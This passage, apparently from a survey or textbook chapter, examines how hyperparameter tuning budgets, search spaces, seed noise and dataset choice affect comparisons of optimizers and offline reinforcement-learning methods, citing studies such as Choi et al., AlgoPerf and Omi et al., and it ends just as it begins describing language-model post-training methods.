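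$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1) g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2) g_t^2, \qquad w_{t+1} = w_t - \alpha\,\frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t} + \epsilon}.$$

Here $w_t$ is a weight, $\alpha$ the learning rate, and $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ set how quickly the averages forget. Adam's inventors added $\epsilon$ only to prevent division by zero, and most people leave it at $10^{-8}$. If $\epsilon$ is much larger than $\sqrt{v_t}$, the denominator is nearly $\epsilon$ for every weight, and the step becomes $(\alpha/\epsilon)\,m_t$. That is momentum with a learning rate of $\alpha/\epsilon$. Adam can therefore reproduce momentum as closely as anyone likes, and the best possible Adam cannot be worse than the best possible momentum. (Adam also corrects its first few steps, which a suitable learning-rate schedule can offset.)

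An optimizer that includes another as a special case should do at least as well when both are tuned perfectly, but a search of realistic size might not find the right settings. Choi, Shallue and colleagues (2019) tested this in *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning*, using quasi-random search with 10, 50 or 100 trials per task on image and language tasks. The more general optimizer never did worse than its special case, within the error bars. On one language task, Adam reached the target error in 60% of the steps that momentum needed. The best values of $\epsilon$ on four tasks spanned ten orders of magnitude. The best ImageNet result, 77.1% accuracy, came from a variant of Adam with $\epsilon = 9475$.

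Wilson and colleagues reported in 2017 that Adam gave worse results than SGD on every task they tried, but they tuned only the learning rate and its decay. Choi and colleagues reran one of these experiments with the original code and got the same ranking. When they also tuned momentum and $\epsilon$, all four optimizers ended with nearly the same test error. A 2019 benchmark by Schneider and colleagues also tuned only the learning rate. In it, momentum beat Adam on an image classifier, and plain SGD was slightly ahead of both on a small language model trained on *War and Peace*. When every optimizer setting was tuned, Adam was best on both tasks and SGD was worst.

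The result depends on how Choi and colleagues chose the ranges. They ran initial experiments on each task to find a suitable search space for each optimizer, and they say this effort is hard to quantify. Their argument also gives no basis for ranking optimizers that cannot reproduce one another, and they found no consistent winner among those.

### The same optimizer in a narrow and a broad search space

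Widening a search space can't make its best configuration worse, but a limited number of trials may not find that configuration. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (Dahl, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated this with AdamW, a version of Adam that also shrinks the weights a little at each step (weight decay). The paper introduced AlgoPerf, a benchmark that measures how long training algorithms take to reach a target score on several tasks.

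They defined two search spaces. The narrow one allowed learning rates from 0.0002 to 0.005 and weight decay from 0.02 to 0.5, with $\beta_1$ fixed at 0.9. The broad one contained it, with learning rates from 0.000005 to 0.02, weight decay from 0.000005 to 2, and $\beta_1$ free. They trained 100 configurations from each space on each of eight tasks, then simulated a researcher with a budget of 20 by drawing 20 of the 100 results and keeping the best, 1,000 times over. The narrow space had the better median on all eight tasks:

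| Task (lower is better) | Narrow space | Broad space |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification, ResNet-50, error | 23.3% | 24.3% |
| Image classification, vision transformer, error | 22.0% | 23.6% |
| Speech recognition, Conformer, word error | 7.6% | 8.1% |
| Speech recognition, DeepSpeech, word error | 11.3% | 12.1% |

The ranges explain the gap. Both sweeps sampled on a logarithmic scale, where the narrow range covers about 39% of the broad one for the learning rate and 25% for weight decay. So only about one in ten draws from the broad space, or two of the 20 trials, would fall inside both narrow ranges.

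A researcher could tune a new method in a well-chosen narrow space and AdamW in the broad one, give each 20 trials, and truthfully report equal budgets. On the vision transformer, this would make AdamW look 1.6 points worse than necessary. A badly chosen narrow space would also do harm. Dahl and colleagues note that, without hindsight, the narrow space might seem to exclude small enough values of weight decay.

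### Optimizer comparisons in 2025 and 2026

Both demonstrations are now old, and most newer candidates to replace AdamW are matrix-based optimizers. AdamW scales each weight separately, while Muon and SOAP transform the update for a whole matrix of weights at once. Papers proposing alternatives to AdamW have often claimed that the new optimizer trains language models up to twice as fast.

Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, tuned AdamW and ten alternatives separately on language models with 130 million to 1.2 billion weights. They measured an optimizer's speed by how little training data it needed to reach a given loss. Tuning only the learning rate in a widely copied AdamW recipe could make it up to twice as fast, so many claimed speedups reflected a weak baseline. No alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW,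 and the speedup from Muon and SOAP fell to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion weights.

Wen and colleagues trained no larger models, so how far that decline continues is unknown. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes the evidence at pretraining scale as favourable to Muon. It cites work in which Muon was roughly twice as compute-efficient as AdamW at training models with billions of weights, and the makers of Kimi K2 used a variant of Muon. But Adam-style optimizers were still the most common in language-model pretraining in mid-2026, according to *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026).

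Careful benchmarks still disagree. Semenov and colleagues found in 2025 that two refinements of AdamW beat Muon, while Wen and colleagues found Muon ahead. Wen and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to batch size and learning rates. Semenov's most thoroughly tuned runs used batches at most a quarter as large as Wen's, and Semenov's team carried over learning rates from smaller models. *Clarifying Shampoo* (2026) adds that neither benchmark tuned SOAP's $\epsilon$ carefully, which may explain why they also disagree about SOAP and Muon.

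The results of a sweep can also depend on whether methods are compared after equal steps or equal running time. In *Optimization Benchmark for Diffusion Models on Dynamical Systems* (2025), Muon and SOAP ended with 18% lower loss than AdamW after the same number of steps. Muon took 1.45 times as long as AdamW for each pass through the data and SOAP took 1.72 times as long, and their lead shrank considerably when the comparison used running time.

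AlgoPerf has held a competition and updated its tasks. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (2025) reports that five entries beat the competition's baseline when the rules allowed tuning for each task, but only one was competitive when every entry had to run without outside tuning. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) reports new results without outside tuning, in which 13 entries each used one fixed configuration on nine tasks. Schedule-Free AdamW, which needs no plan for lowering the learning rate, came first again.

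Second place went to an entry named after AdEMAMix, a method that adds a slowly changing average of past gradients to AdamW. The entry phased in this average over 500,000 steps, but the longest task was planned to run for only about 113,000 steps, so the average had almost no influence. Kasimbeg and colleagues conclude that the entry was in effect a well-tuned AdamW. Another entry that did use the extra average came twelfth.

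### What counts as equal tuning?

Researchers agree that a baseline deserves proper tuning, but not on what makes the tuning fair.

One answer is to give every method the same number of trials. S, Mai and colleagues (2020), in *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning*, compare optimizers by the score that a random search of a given size can be expected to find. With $N$ trained configurations sorted from worst to best, $s_{(1)}, \dots, s_{(N)}$, the expected best of $k$ random draws (with replacement) is

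$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_{(i)}\left[\left(\frac{i}{N}\right)^k - \left(\frac{i-1}{N}\right)^k\right].$$

Suppose 5% of one method's configurations score 90 and the rest score 70, while every configuration of a second method scores 85. The first method's expected best score after $k$ trials is $90 - 20 \times 0.95^k$, which is 74.5 after five trials and doesn't exceed the second method's 85 until the 28th. On nine tasks, S and colleagues found that tuning only Adam's learning rate and leaving its other hyperparameters at the published defaults was the most reliable choice, even with large budgets.

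Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *How Much Progress Have We Made in Neural Network Training?*, object that random search makes sensitive methods look worse than they are, because it trains every bad configuration to the end, whereas a person would stop a run that was obviously failing. Their protocol uses Hyperband, a procedure that stops weak configurations early and uses the saved time to train the rest. When volunteers tuned SGD's learning rate by hand, their progress resembled Hyperband's more than random search's. But early stopping is also biased against configurations that start slowly. Wen and colleagues found that the loss curves of different optimizers can cross late in training, as the learning rate falls.

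Xiong and colleagues also gave all optimizers the same search space, so that nobody could favour one by choosing its ranges. Choi and colleagues had argued against this because settings with the same name can mean different things in different methods. Recent measurements support their argument. The best learning rate for Muon was about twice AdamW's in the diffusion benchmark and about a third of AdamW's in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*. In Wen and colleagues' sweeps, the best weight decay was about 0.1 for AdamW and 0.6 for Lion, a related optimizer. A shared grid centred on AdamW's values would put methods like Muon and Lion at a disadvantage.

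Choi's and Wen's experiments instead give each method its own search space. S and colleagues criticise Choi's ranges because people picked them by hand for each dataset, so much of the tuning effort isn't counted in the official budget. They would make the search range part of the optimizer's definition and use the same range on every dataset.

Running each method with its published defaults takes the least compute, and many users do the same. However, defaults carry over poorly between tasks. Dahl and colleagues trained 100 configurations of each of four optimizers on eight tasks. Every configuration did at least 16.9% worse on at least one task than the best configuration for that task. AlgoPerf's contest without outside tuning applies the same idea strictly, because designers have to commit to defaults that work on all the tasks.

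These standards can produce different winners from the same runs. Kasimbeg and colleagues trained 100 configurations each of four optimizers on nine tasks and scored each configuration by its speed relative to a time limit:

| Optimizer | Settings searched | Median configuration | Best single configuration for all tasks | Best configuration for each task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiLoCo (AdamW inside a slower outer loop) | 4 | 0.43 | 0.79 | 1.28 |
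| NAdamW (AdamW with look-ahead momentum) | 3 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 1.51 |
| Muon | 5 | 0.06 | 0.93 | 1.97 |
| AdEMAMix | 7 | 0.00 | 0.58 | 1.40 |

With five trials or fewer, DiLoCo had the highest expected score. NAdamW had the best single configuration, and Muon was the fastest for someone who could tune every task separately. (Some of the times are projections for runs that had not yet reached the target.)

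No single tuning rule is fair for every purpose. Dahl and colleagues propose treating the tuning protocol, including the search space, as part of the method. A paper that follows this advice compares "Muon with these ranges and 20 trials" against "AdamW with those ranges and 20 trials". If it also plots the best score against the number of trials, readers can compare the methods at the number of trials they can run. The sweeps must also optimize for the same goal. A baseline tuned for the lowest possible error, with a generous number of steps, will look slow beside a method tuned to reach that error quickly.

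### The best of 50 equally good configurations

Even a well-designed sweep tends to overestimate its winner's score. Suppose a new method has 50 configurations, all exactly as good as the baseline, and each is trained once. If scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$ across seeds, the highest of the 50 will on average be about $2.2\sigma$ above the true value, while the baseline, also trained once, will on average be at the true value. With $\sigma = 0.5$ points, the new method will appear about 1.1 points better than the baseline on average.

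The new method will almost always come out ahead. All 51 runs are equally likely to have the highest score, and only one of them is the baseline's, so the baseline wins only one time in 51.

| Configurations tried, one run each | Average overstatement of the winner | Chance of beating an equally good baseline run once |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.2 $\sigma$ | 83% |
| 10 | 1.5 $\sigma$ | 91% |
| 20 | 1.9 $\sigma$ | 95% |
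| 50 | 2.2 $\sigma$ | 98% |
| 100 | 2.5 $\sigma$ | 99% |

Reporting the best result of a sweep creates the same bias as picking a lucky seed, except that the researcher seems to be doing careful work. Tuning the baseline a little does not help much. If two methods are equally good and their scores differ only by noise, a new method with 50 configurations beats a baseline with five 50 times out of 55. Equal sweeps remove the bias only if both methods are equally noisy. If one has a standard deviation of 2 points and the other 1 point, the noisier method gains an average advantage of about 2.2 points when each reports its best of 50 configurations.

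In practice, some configurations really are better than others. Suppose their true quality has standard deviation $\tau$, and the seed adds noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The observed scores then have standard deviation $\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2}$, and on average a fraction $\sigma^2/(\tau^2+\sigma^2)$ of the winner's lead over the average configuration is luck. If $\tau = \sigma$, the best of 50 configurations appears to be $3.2\sigma$ above average, and half of that lead is luck. If $\tau = 3\sigma$, the part due to luck falls to about $0.7\sigma$.

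The remedy is to retrain the winning configuration with seeds that the sweep didn't use. These new runs weren't selected for their results, so their average estimates the configuration's real performance. The baseline needs new runs too. With ten for each, a sweep of 50 runs grows to 70. Dahl and colleagues retrained the winners of two AdamW tuning sweeps on ImageNet, one with a longer training schedule than the other, using 20 seeds each. The median errors were 22.6% and 22.7%, a difference that is hard to detect when individual runs ranged from 22.4% to 23.0%.

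Retraining the chosen configuration with fresh seeds corrects its reported score, but doesn't change which configuration was chosen. In the example with $\tau = \sigma$, the chosen configuration is really 1.6 $\sigma$ above average, while the best of the 50 is 2.2 $\sigma$ above. Retraining the top few with several seeds before choosing narrows this gap, but the reported score then needs another set of new seeds. Fresh seeds also don't remove luck with the validation examples, so the final score should come from test examples that the sweep did not use.

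The same noise can affect every step of a search. Wen and colleagues changed one setting at a time and kept a change if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, the loss of a model of similar size had a standard deviation of about 0.008 between seeds. If Wen and colleagues' runs varied as much, a change with no real effect would pass their threshold in about 40% of comparisons between two single runs. Their noise may well have been smaller, because the two studies used different data and recipes.

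### Reading a sensitivity sweep against seed variation

The first check on a sensitivity sweep is whether the settings changed the score more than the seeds did. *Deep Adaptive Bayesian Screening* (Lejeune Herman, Strouwen and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to plan experiments that find which of many candidate factors affect an outcome. The F1 score, from 0 to 1, measures how well the factors the network flags match the ones that matter. The paper varies 11 hyperparameters one at a time around a baseline, which gives 25 settings besides the baseline, each run with five seeds.

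The 25 settings scored between 0.254 and 0.315, against a baseline average of 0.276. That whole range fits inside the range of single baseline runs, which scored from 0.224 to 0.362 with a standard deviation of 0.044. The paper gives the number of baseline seeds as five in one place and 12 in another, and its standard error of 0.013 is consistent with 12.

That comparison is a little too generous, because each of the 25 scores is an average over five seeds, with a standard error of only $0.044/\sqrt{5} \approx 0.020$. If the settings made no difference, the 25 averages would have a standard deviation of about 0.020. Their actual standard deviation is 0.018, so seed variation alone can account for the entire spread.

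Lejeune Herman and colleagues report that three settings were significantly better than the baseline, and remark that this is what 25 comparisons at the 5% level produce by chance. The expected number of false alarms is $25 \times 0.05 = 1.25$. If the tests were independent, three or more would occur with probability

$$1 - \left(0.95^{25} + 25 \times 0.05 \times 0.95^{24} + 300 \times 0.05^2 \times 0.95^{23}\right) \approx 0.13.$$

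Three is more than twice the expected number, so the remark is somewhat too strong, but it is not a surprising result.

The tests are not independent, however, because they all use the same baseline. Twenty of the 25 settings scored above it, and the average across all 25 was 0.293. The baseline runs may have been a little unlucky, since they fell only 0.017 below that average, which is 1.3 standard errors. An unlucky baseline would bias every comparison towards an improvement, and all three significant results were improvements.

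The paper's averages and standard errors suggest which three settings these were, and none of them had the highest score. Each setting's five runs happened to agree closely, which made its estimated standard error small. If all configurations have the baseline's standard deviation of 0.044, the standard error of a gap is $0.044\sqrt{1/5 + 1/12} \approx 0.023$, and a gap has to exceed 0.046 to be significant. The largest gap was 0.039, so none of the 25 is significant.

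This does not show that the settings are unimportant. A sweep of this size has a 90% chance of detecting a true effect only if the effect is at least about 0.076, more than a quarter of the baseline score. Doubling the training time raised the score by 0.035, with a 95% interval of roughly −0.01 to +0.08, so it may have helped a good deal. Lejeune Herman and colleagues took this result as a sign that the shorter training was close to the ceiling, but that is a claim of equivalence, which needs an equivalence margin and more seeds to support it. Large effects were easy to detect. In a separate test, removing a penalty that stops the network from repeating the same experiment cut the score from 0.276 to 0.070.

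### Settings that only work together

One-at-a-time sweeps have a limitation that extra seeds cannot fix. Two settings interact if the effect of one depends on the value of the other, and a sweep that never changes both cannot detect this. Adam's learning rate and $\epsilon$ are an example. Suppose gradients are steady at about 0.01 and training works well when the weights move by about 0.001 per step. The formula for Adam's update gives these step sizes:

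| | $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$ | $\epsilon = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.00001 |
| Learning rate 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.001 |

Starting from the top left, raising $\epsilon$ alone makes the steps a hundred times too small, and raising the learning rate alone makes them a hundred times too large, so a one-at-a-time sweep would rule out both changes. Raising both together keeps the steps the right size and makes Adam behave like momentum. Choi and colleagues found some of their best results in this regime.

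Repeating the procedure may not help. Wen and colleagues cycled through the hyperparameters, kept each improvement and stopped when no single change lowered the loss enough. They describe the result as a coordinate-wise local optimum, which means that changing two hyperparameters together may still give a better configuration. In the example above, this search would stop at its starting configuration.

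Detecting an interaction takes runs that change both settings. If $y_0$ is the baseline score, $y_A$ and $y_B$ the scores after one change each, and $y_{AB}$ the score after both, the interaction is

$$(y_{AB} - y_B) - (y_A - y_0).$$

Kasimbeg and colleagues tested Muon with every combination of two sets of hyperparameters and two versions of the code. The faster code raised the AlgoPerf score from 0.297 to 0.314 with the old hyperparameters and from 0.383 to 0.423 with the new ones. The gain was more than twice as large with the better-tuned hyperparameters, so testing with only the old ones would have understated it.

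Testing every combination of hyperparameter values quickly becomes impractical. A full grid over the values that Lejeune Herman and colleagues tried would contain 393,660 configurations. At ten minutes a run and five seeds per configuration, the grid would take one GPU about 37 years. Statisticians have long used designs that run a chosen fraction of the combinations, on the assumption that only a few factors matter. Random search is a simpler alternative, because every draw changes all the settings.

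An analysis of a sweep can still miss interactions between hyperparameters. Kasimbeg and colleagues measured each hyperparameter's importance by how far its values in the best 10% of runs differed from all the values tried. The learning rate $\alpha$ was consistently one of the two most important. But if good runs need $\alpha$ and $\epsilon$ to rise together, each may take almost any value among the best runs, and both will look unimportant by this measure. Choi and colleagues avoided this problem by searching over $\epsilon$ and $\alpha/\epsilon$ instead of $\epsilon$ and $\alpha$, so each draw directly set the size of a momentum-like step.

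## Do rankings on fixed datasets survive a change of datasets, tuning budget or seed?

A tuned comparison on a fixed dataset ranks methods under one set of conditions. Testing whether the ranking holds under others requires varying the data, tuning budget and seeds, which takes more compute than most teams have. Omi and colleagues did this for offline learning, using nearly a million GPU-hours. They trained 162,864 policies with ten algorithms on 114 fixed datasets from Minari or built with its tools, and tried about 200 configurations for most algorithm-dataset pairs.

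Half of the datasets are for continuous control, where a policy sets quantities such as the force at each joint of a robot. The other half are Atari games, where the policy chooses among a few buttons. Only five of the algorithms were trained on the Atari datasets. A score of 0 matches a policy that acts at random, and 1 matches the average recorded episode. Omi and colleagues combined scores across datasets with the interquartile mean and with the optimality gap, which is the average amount by which scores fall short of 1.

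They compared rankings with Kendall's tau. If two rankings of $n$ methods put $C$ pairs of methods in the same order and $D$ pairs in opposite orders, then

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}.$$

Without ties, the share of pairs that two rankings order differently is $(1-\tau)/2$, where $\tau$ is Kendall's tau. A tau of 1 means that the rankings are identical, 0.8 means that they order one pair in ten differently, and 0 means that they order half of the pairs differently, as expected for unrelated rankings.

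### What tuning does to a ranking

Researchers often run a rival method with its published settings. Omi and colleagues did this on 49 continuous-control datasets, using each method's official code, three seeds, and the settings its inventors recommend or used for the most similar dataset. BCQ, which considers only actions like those in the dataset, beat IQL. After full sweeps of both, IQL was ahead by both summary measures. The tuned versions used different code, so tuning may not explain the whole reversal.

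On 25 environments, full tuning raised the interquartile mean score of six of the methods from 0.47, with a software library's default settings, to 0.93. Omi and colleagues also built better defaults by taking the median value of each numerical hyperparameter among the best tenth of trials on other environments. These defaults reached 0.70 without any tuning on the target environment.

In continuous control, most of the improvement in score came within the first 25 to 50 trials, but the ranking took longer to approach the full-sweep ranking. The leading methods scored close together, so small late gains could still change their order. On Atari, by contrast, the ranking mostly settled within 10 to 25 trials, while the best scores kept rising. Only five methods were compared on Atari, and BCQ scored about 0.05 against 0.84 to 0.99 for the others, so the order within four of the ten pairs was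 clear from the start.

This test compares the ranking from a partial sweep with the ranking from the complete sweep of 200 trials. Their agreement must rise as the partial sweep approaches 200 trials, whether or not 200 trials are enough to settle the ranking. Only a second, independent set of sweeps would show whether the final ranking had settled.

The same number of trials can also give one method a more thorough search than another. ACT, which predicts short sequences of actions and came first overall in continuous control, has six tuned hyperparameters and BCQ has 11, so 200 trials cover ACT's search space more densely. Omi and colleagues chose configurations by running the policies in a simulator, so their ranking applies to teams that can test policies before choosing one.

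For the overall ranking, they scored each method by the average of the best quarter of its configurations. This favours methods that work under many settings over methods that work well only under a few, and methods can differ greatly in how many settings work for them. In *Beyond Success Rates*, Töpperwien, Mohan and Lindauer (2026) trained four offline methods that learn to reach a given goal, each with the same 64 combinations of two hyperparameters and five seeds per combination. On a medium-sized maze, 59% of QRL's configurations and 66% of CRL's came within a tenth of the method's own best success rate, compared with 3% each for GCIQL and GCIVL.

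The ranking of the four methods hardly depended on the scoring rule. Ranking them by their best configuration or by their average over configurations gave the same order in 23 of the 24 pairwise comparisons across four tasks. The exception was CRL against QRL on the medium maze, where their best success rates were 0.83 and 0.84. When Töpperwien and colleagues drew 1,000 random sets of 32 of the 64 configurations, the order by average success changed only between CRL and QRL on the two mazes. A smaller tuning budget therefore mainly changes the order of methods that are nearly tied.

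### Do settings matter more than seeds?

To measure seed variation, Omi and colleagues trained one strong configuration per pairing, at the 95th percentile of its sweep, with five seeds. They then compared the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) across configurations and across seeds. It was larger across configurations in 92% of 731 pairings, and in 83% after they removed outlying configurations. They conclude that extra seeds cannot make up for a poor search.

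Each configuration ran once, so the spread across configurations includes seed variation. Even if settings had no effect and scores followed a bell curve, the standard deviation of 200 runs would exceed that of five runs about 59% of the time, because a few runs usually understate the spread. Dividing by the mean also inflates the figure for settings, since failed configurations raise the standard deviation and lower the mean. Both 92% and 83% are still far above the 59% baseline, so the settings clearly mattered.

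How much the hyperparameter settings mattered depends on the search space. The sweeps drew learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.01, a range of three powers of ten. Suppose a method's score falls by 2 points for every tenfold increase in learning rate. If the learning rates are spread evenly on a log scale, the scores have a standard deviation of $2 \times 3/\sqrt{12} \approx 1.7$ points over this range, but only 0.6 over a single power of ten. If the standard deviation across seeds is 1 point, settings would matter more than seeds with the wide range and less with the narrow one.

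Omi and colleagues checked whether their ranges were too narrow by counting how often the best tenth of trials lay near an edge. They found almost no excess there, but a range that is much too wide would also pass this check. When they removed 10% and then 25% of the runs nearest the edges, each algorithm's most influential hyperparameter stayed the same. This confirms which hyperparameter matters most, but does not measure how much of the total variation comes from the width of the ranges.

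Among the best quarter of configurations, settings and seeds caused similar variation in scores. This is partly because the configurations were selected by score. The best quarter of any normally distributed set of scores has only about half the standard deviation of the whole set, even if the scores are pure noise. The similar variation therefore does not show that these configurations are equally good.

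The ranking changed little when the seeds changed. When Omi and colleagues rebuilt the continuous-control ranking from the separately seeded runs, its tau with the original was 0.94 by interquartile mean and 0.83 by optimality gap, so about 3% and 8% of pairs changed order. This test averages over many datasets, which removes much of the seed noise, so a ranking on a single dataset would be less stable.

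Shihab, Akter and colleagues (2026), in *CODS*, propose a way to select a tenth of an offline dataset for reuse across many training runs. The selection is partly random, so they made five selections for each pairing of dataset and learning method and trained on each with three seeds. In a study of four pairings, they attribute 71% of the variance to the dataset and configuration, 17% to the selection seed and 12% to the training seed.

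"Configuration" here appears to mean a dataset paired with a learning method at fixed settings, so the 71% does not measure the effect of tuning and cannot confirm or contradict the 92%. The 71% is also a rough estimate, because four pairings give very little information about how much pairings differ in general. If the differences follow a bell curve, the true share could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%.

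Taken at face value, the shares imply that a fixed number of training runs should be spread over many pairings. If a single run has a total variance of 100, the average of 60 runs over four pairings, with five selections per pairing and three seeds per selection, has a variance of $71/4 + 17/20 + 12/60 \approx 18.8$. Spreading the 60 runs over 20 pairings, with one selection per pairing and three seeds per selection, reduces the variance to 4.6. Comparisons between methods that share datasets gain less from extra datasets than these figures suggest, because part of the difference between pairings is the dataset effect, which cancels.

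Töpperwien and colleagues report seed variances between 0.001 and 0.006 and conclude that seed noise does not drive their main differences. On a success rate from 0 to 1, these variances correspond to standard deviations of about 3 to 8 percentage points. Seed noise could easily reverse the ranking of CRL and QRL on the mazes, but not that of methods that differ by 50 points.

The study probably understates seed variation for the configurations that matter most. After the first quarter of training, every run restarted from one shared checkpoint (a saved copy of a partly trained model), so later differences came only from the order and labelling of the data. The reported variance also averages over all 64 configurations, including any that almost always fail and so have little room to vary. For CRL and QRL, the more successful configurations often varied more.

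### Different datasets, different winners

Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021), in *The Benchmark Lottery*, had already argued that a method's reputation depends partly on whether it happens to suit its field's standard tasks. They re-ranked 55 models on each of the 70 possible four-task subsets of SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks, and found six different winners. They also compared seven offline reinforcement learning methods. Rankings on single tasks had an average tau with the overall ranking of about 0.49 for 46 Atari games and 0.54 for nine control tasks, so roughly a quarter of the pairs of methods changed order.

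Dehghani and colleagues also explain why such a bias can last. Reviewers ask for results on the established benchmark, and new methods start from the code and settings of earlier winners, so a very different approach has to compete with years of tuning. In fields without a fixed standard, including reinforcement learning, researchers can more freely choose tasks that suit their method.

The winner can change for two reasons. Some of the winners may have been nearly tied, because many of the 55 language models were variants of the same basic design. In other cases there is a method-by-dataset interaction, meaning that different methods are best for different data.

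Omi and colleagues repeated the exercise with thoroughly tuned methods. They drew 2,000 random subsets of the 57 continuous-control datasets at each of four sizes and counted how often an algorithm other than ACT came first by both the interquartile mean and the optimality gap:

| Datasets in the subset | Share of the full set | Subsets with a different winner |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 24.7% |
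| 12 | 21% | 23.8% |
| 15 | 26% | 20.8% |
| 20 | 35% | 15.5% |

With 25 datasets, the rate fell to about 10%. Subsets on which the two measures disagreed about the winner are not counted, so the winner was in doubt more often than the table shows. Omi and colleagues also searched the subsets and found a subset of 12 datasets on which ACT clearly won, one of 10 on which Decision Transformer (DT) did, and another of 12 on which BCQ did. DT predicts each action from the preceding events and a target return. Published comparisons often use about 10 to 12 datasets, so a team could assemble a benchmark of ordinary size that favours its own method.

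These rates probably understate how much a ranking would change on new data, because every subset is also part of the full set that serves as the reference. Suppose the gap between two methods varies from dataset to dataset with variance $s^2$, and the datasets are independent. The average gap on $n$ datasets differs from the average gap on the full set of $N$ with variance

$$\frac{s^2}{n}\left(1 - \frac{n}{N}\right).$$

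If the comparison were with $N$ new datasets instead, the minus sign would become a plus, and the standard deviation of the difference would be 44% larger for $n = 20$ and $N = 57$. With the minus sign, the formula gives zero at $n = N$, although the 57 datasets are themselves only a sample.

Another experiment by Omi and colleagues avoids the overlap. They held out all the datasets from one environment family at a time, ranked the ten algorithms by their average score on the rest, and compared this with the ranking on each held-out dataset. The average tau was 0.32, so about a third of pairs of algorithms changed order. The top three algorithms on the other datasets included the best algorithm on the held-out dataset 47% of the time, while three algorithms picked at random would include it 30% of the time.

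Some of the disagreement was predictable. Omi and colleagues trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict each algorithm's score from properties of the dataset such as its source and the length of its episodes. The three algorithms it recommended included the winner 63% of the time. Trying all three and keeping the best gave a score that was on average 0.03 points below the winner's, compared with 0.09 points below for the three algorithms that did best on the other datasets. Someone who can try several methods therefore often loses little from a wrong ranking.

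### Human, scripted and machine-generated records

Omi and colleagues also grouped the 57 datasets by the source of their records: people (7 datasets), scripted controllers (8), policies trained by reinforcement learning (32), a planner combined with such a policy (6), and policies trained at least partly to imitate other records (4). They ranked the algorithms within each group and compared the rankings for every pair of groups. The average tau was about 0.17, compared with 0.26 for random groups of the same sizes.

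Of the algorithm pairs, 41% changed order between sources and 37% between random groups. Most of the disagreement therefore comes from ranking ten algorithms on a handful of datasets, which gives unstable results whatever the source. The source accounts for at most the remaining four percentage points, and even these may come from the tasks, which largely differ from one source to another. All eight scripted datasets show a ball moving through a maze, all six from a planner and a policy show a four-legged robot in a maze, and 28 of the 32 from trained policies belong to one collection of simulated robots.

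Only the four robot-hand tasks come with several kinds of record for the same task. On one of them, opening a door, the source made an enormous difference:

| Records of the door task | DT | ACT |
|---|---|---|
| Human demonstrations | 0.04 | 0.52 |
| Demonstrations mixed with a policy's imitations | 1.23 | 0.06 |
| An expert policy trained by reinforcement learning | 1.05 | 1.04 |

Scores are comparable only within a row, because 1 stands for the average record in that dataset. Each score averages the best quarter of about 200 configurations, so poor tuning or unlucky seeds are unlikely to explain this reversal. The reversal between AWAC and IQL on Minari's nail-hammering task, by contrast, was based on three seeds per score. This example shows that changing the records can change which method wins on the same task, but one task cannot show how common such reversals are.

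The goal-reaching methods of Töpperwien and colleagues changed places just as sharply between tasks. Each figure is the success rate of the method's best configuration:

| Task | QRL | CRL | GCIVL | GCIQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot in a medium maze | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Robot in a large maze | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| Robot arm moving a cube | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| Robot arm in a scene with several objects | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.73 | 0.87 |

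The tau between the medium maze and either robot-arm task is −0.67, so five of the six pairs of methods change order. Tests on mazes alone would favor QRL or CRL, and more seeds or a larger sweep would only strengthen that conclusion.

Changing the dataset within one task had much less effect on the ranking here. On the medium maze, Töpperwien and colleagues also trained the methods on a harder dataset that requires a policy to combine parts of different recorded routes. Every method's best success rate fell by about a third or more, but the order of the four methods stayed the same. When ranked by average success over all configurations, however, GCIVL overtook CRL.

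Good settings carried over between datasets less reliably than the ranking of methods did. The rank correlation between a configuration's success on the two datasets was 0.59 for GCIVL, 0.44 for QRL, 0.27 for CRL and −0.12 for GCIQL. For CRL and GCIQL, the data are consistent with no relationship. The runs on the harder dataset did not restart from shared checkpoints. This difference in procedure alone reorders GCIQL's configurations, so GCIQL's correlation does not isolate the effect of the data. Still, tuning on one dataset and reusing the settings on another could put some methods at a disadvantage.

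Some rankings hold on almost every dataset. Shihab and colleagues compared their selection procedure with six others on 20 pairings of dataset and learning method. Theirs beat each rival on at least 19 of the 20 pairings, and its average lead over the closest one was 4.7 points. The pairings come from only seven datasets, and the procedure's inventors ran the comparison, but a lead that is large compared with how much it varies between datasets does not depend on which of those datasets a researcher picks.

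## How well do these controls work when the methods train language models?

Language models are usually built in two stages. Pretraining teaches a network to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large amount of text, and post-training adapts it to follow instructions or solve problems. Researchers compare methods for both stages but seldom repeat the runs. *SPICE* (2026), on pretraining across machines that exchange only some of their weights, uses one seed per configuration because repeated runs need so much computing time, and uses that time for tuning instead. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) uses three seeds for models of up to 3.1 billion weights and describes this as uncommon. One of its configurations failed to train on one seed but worked on the other two, so a single run would have made it look either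 useless or reliable.

Post-training costs much less, which makes it the better place to see what the controls can do.

### Four ways to post-train a model

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues next-token prediction on a smaller set of good answers. Its loss is $-\log \pi(y \mid x)$, where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$.

For a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, DPO minimizes $\log(1 + e^{-z})$ with

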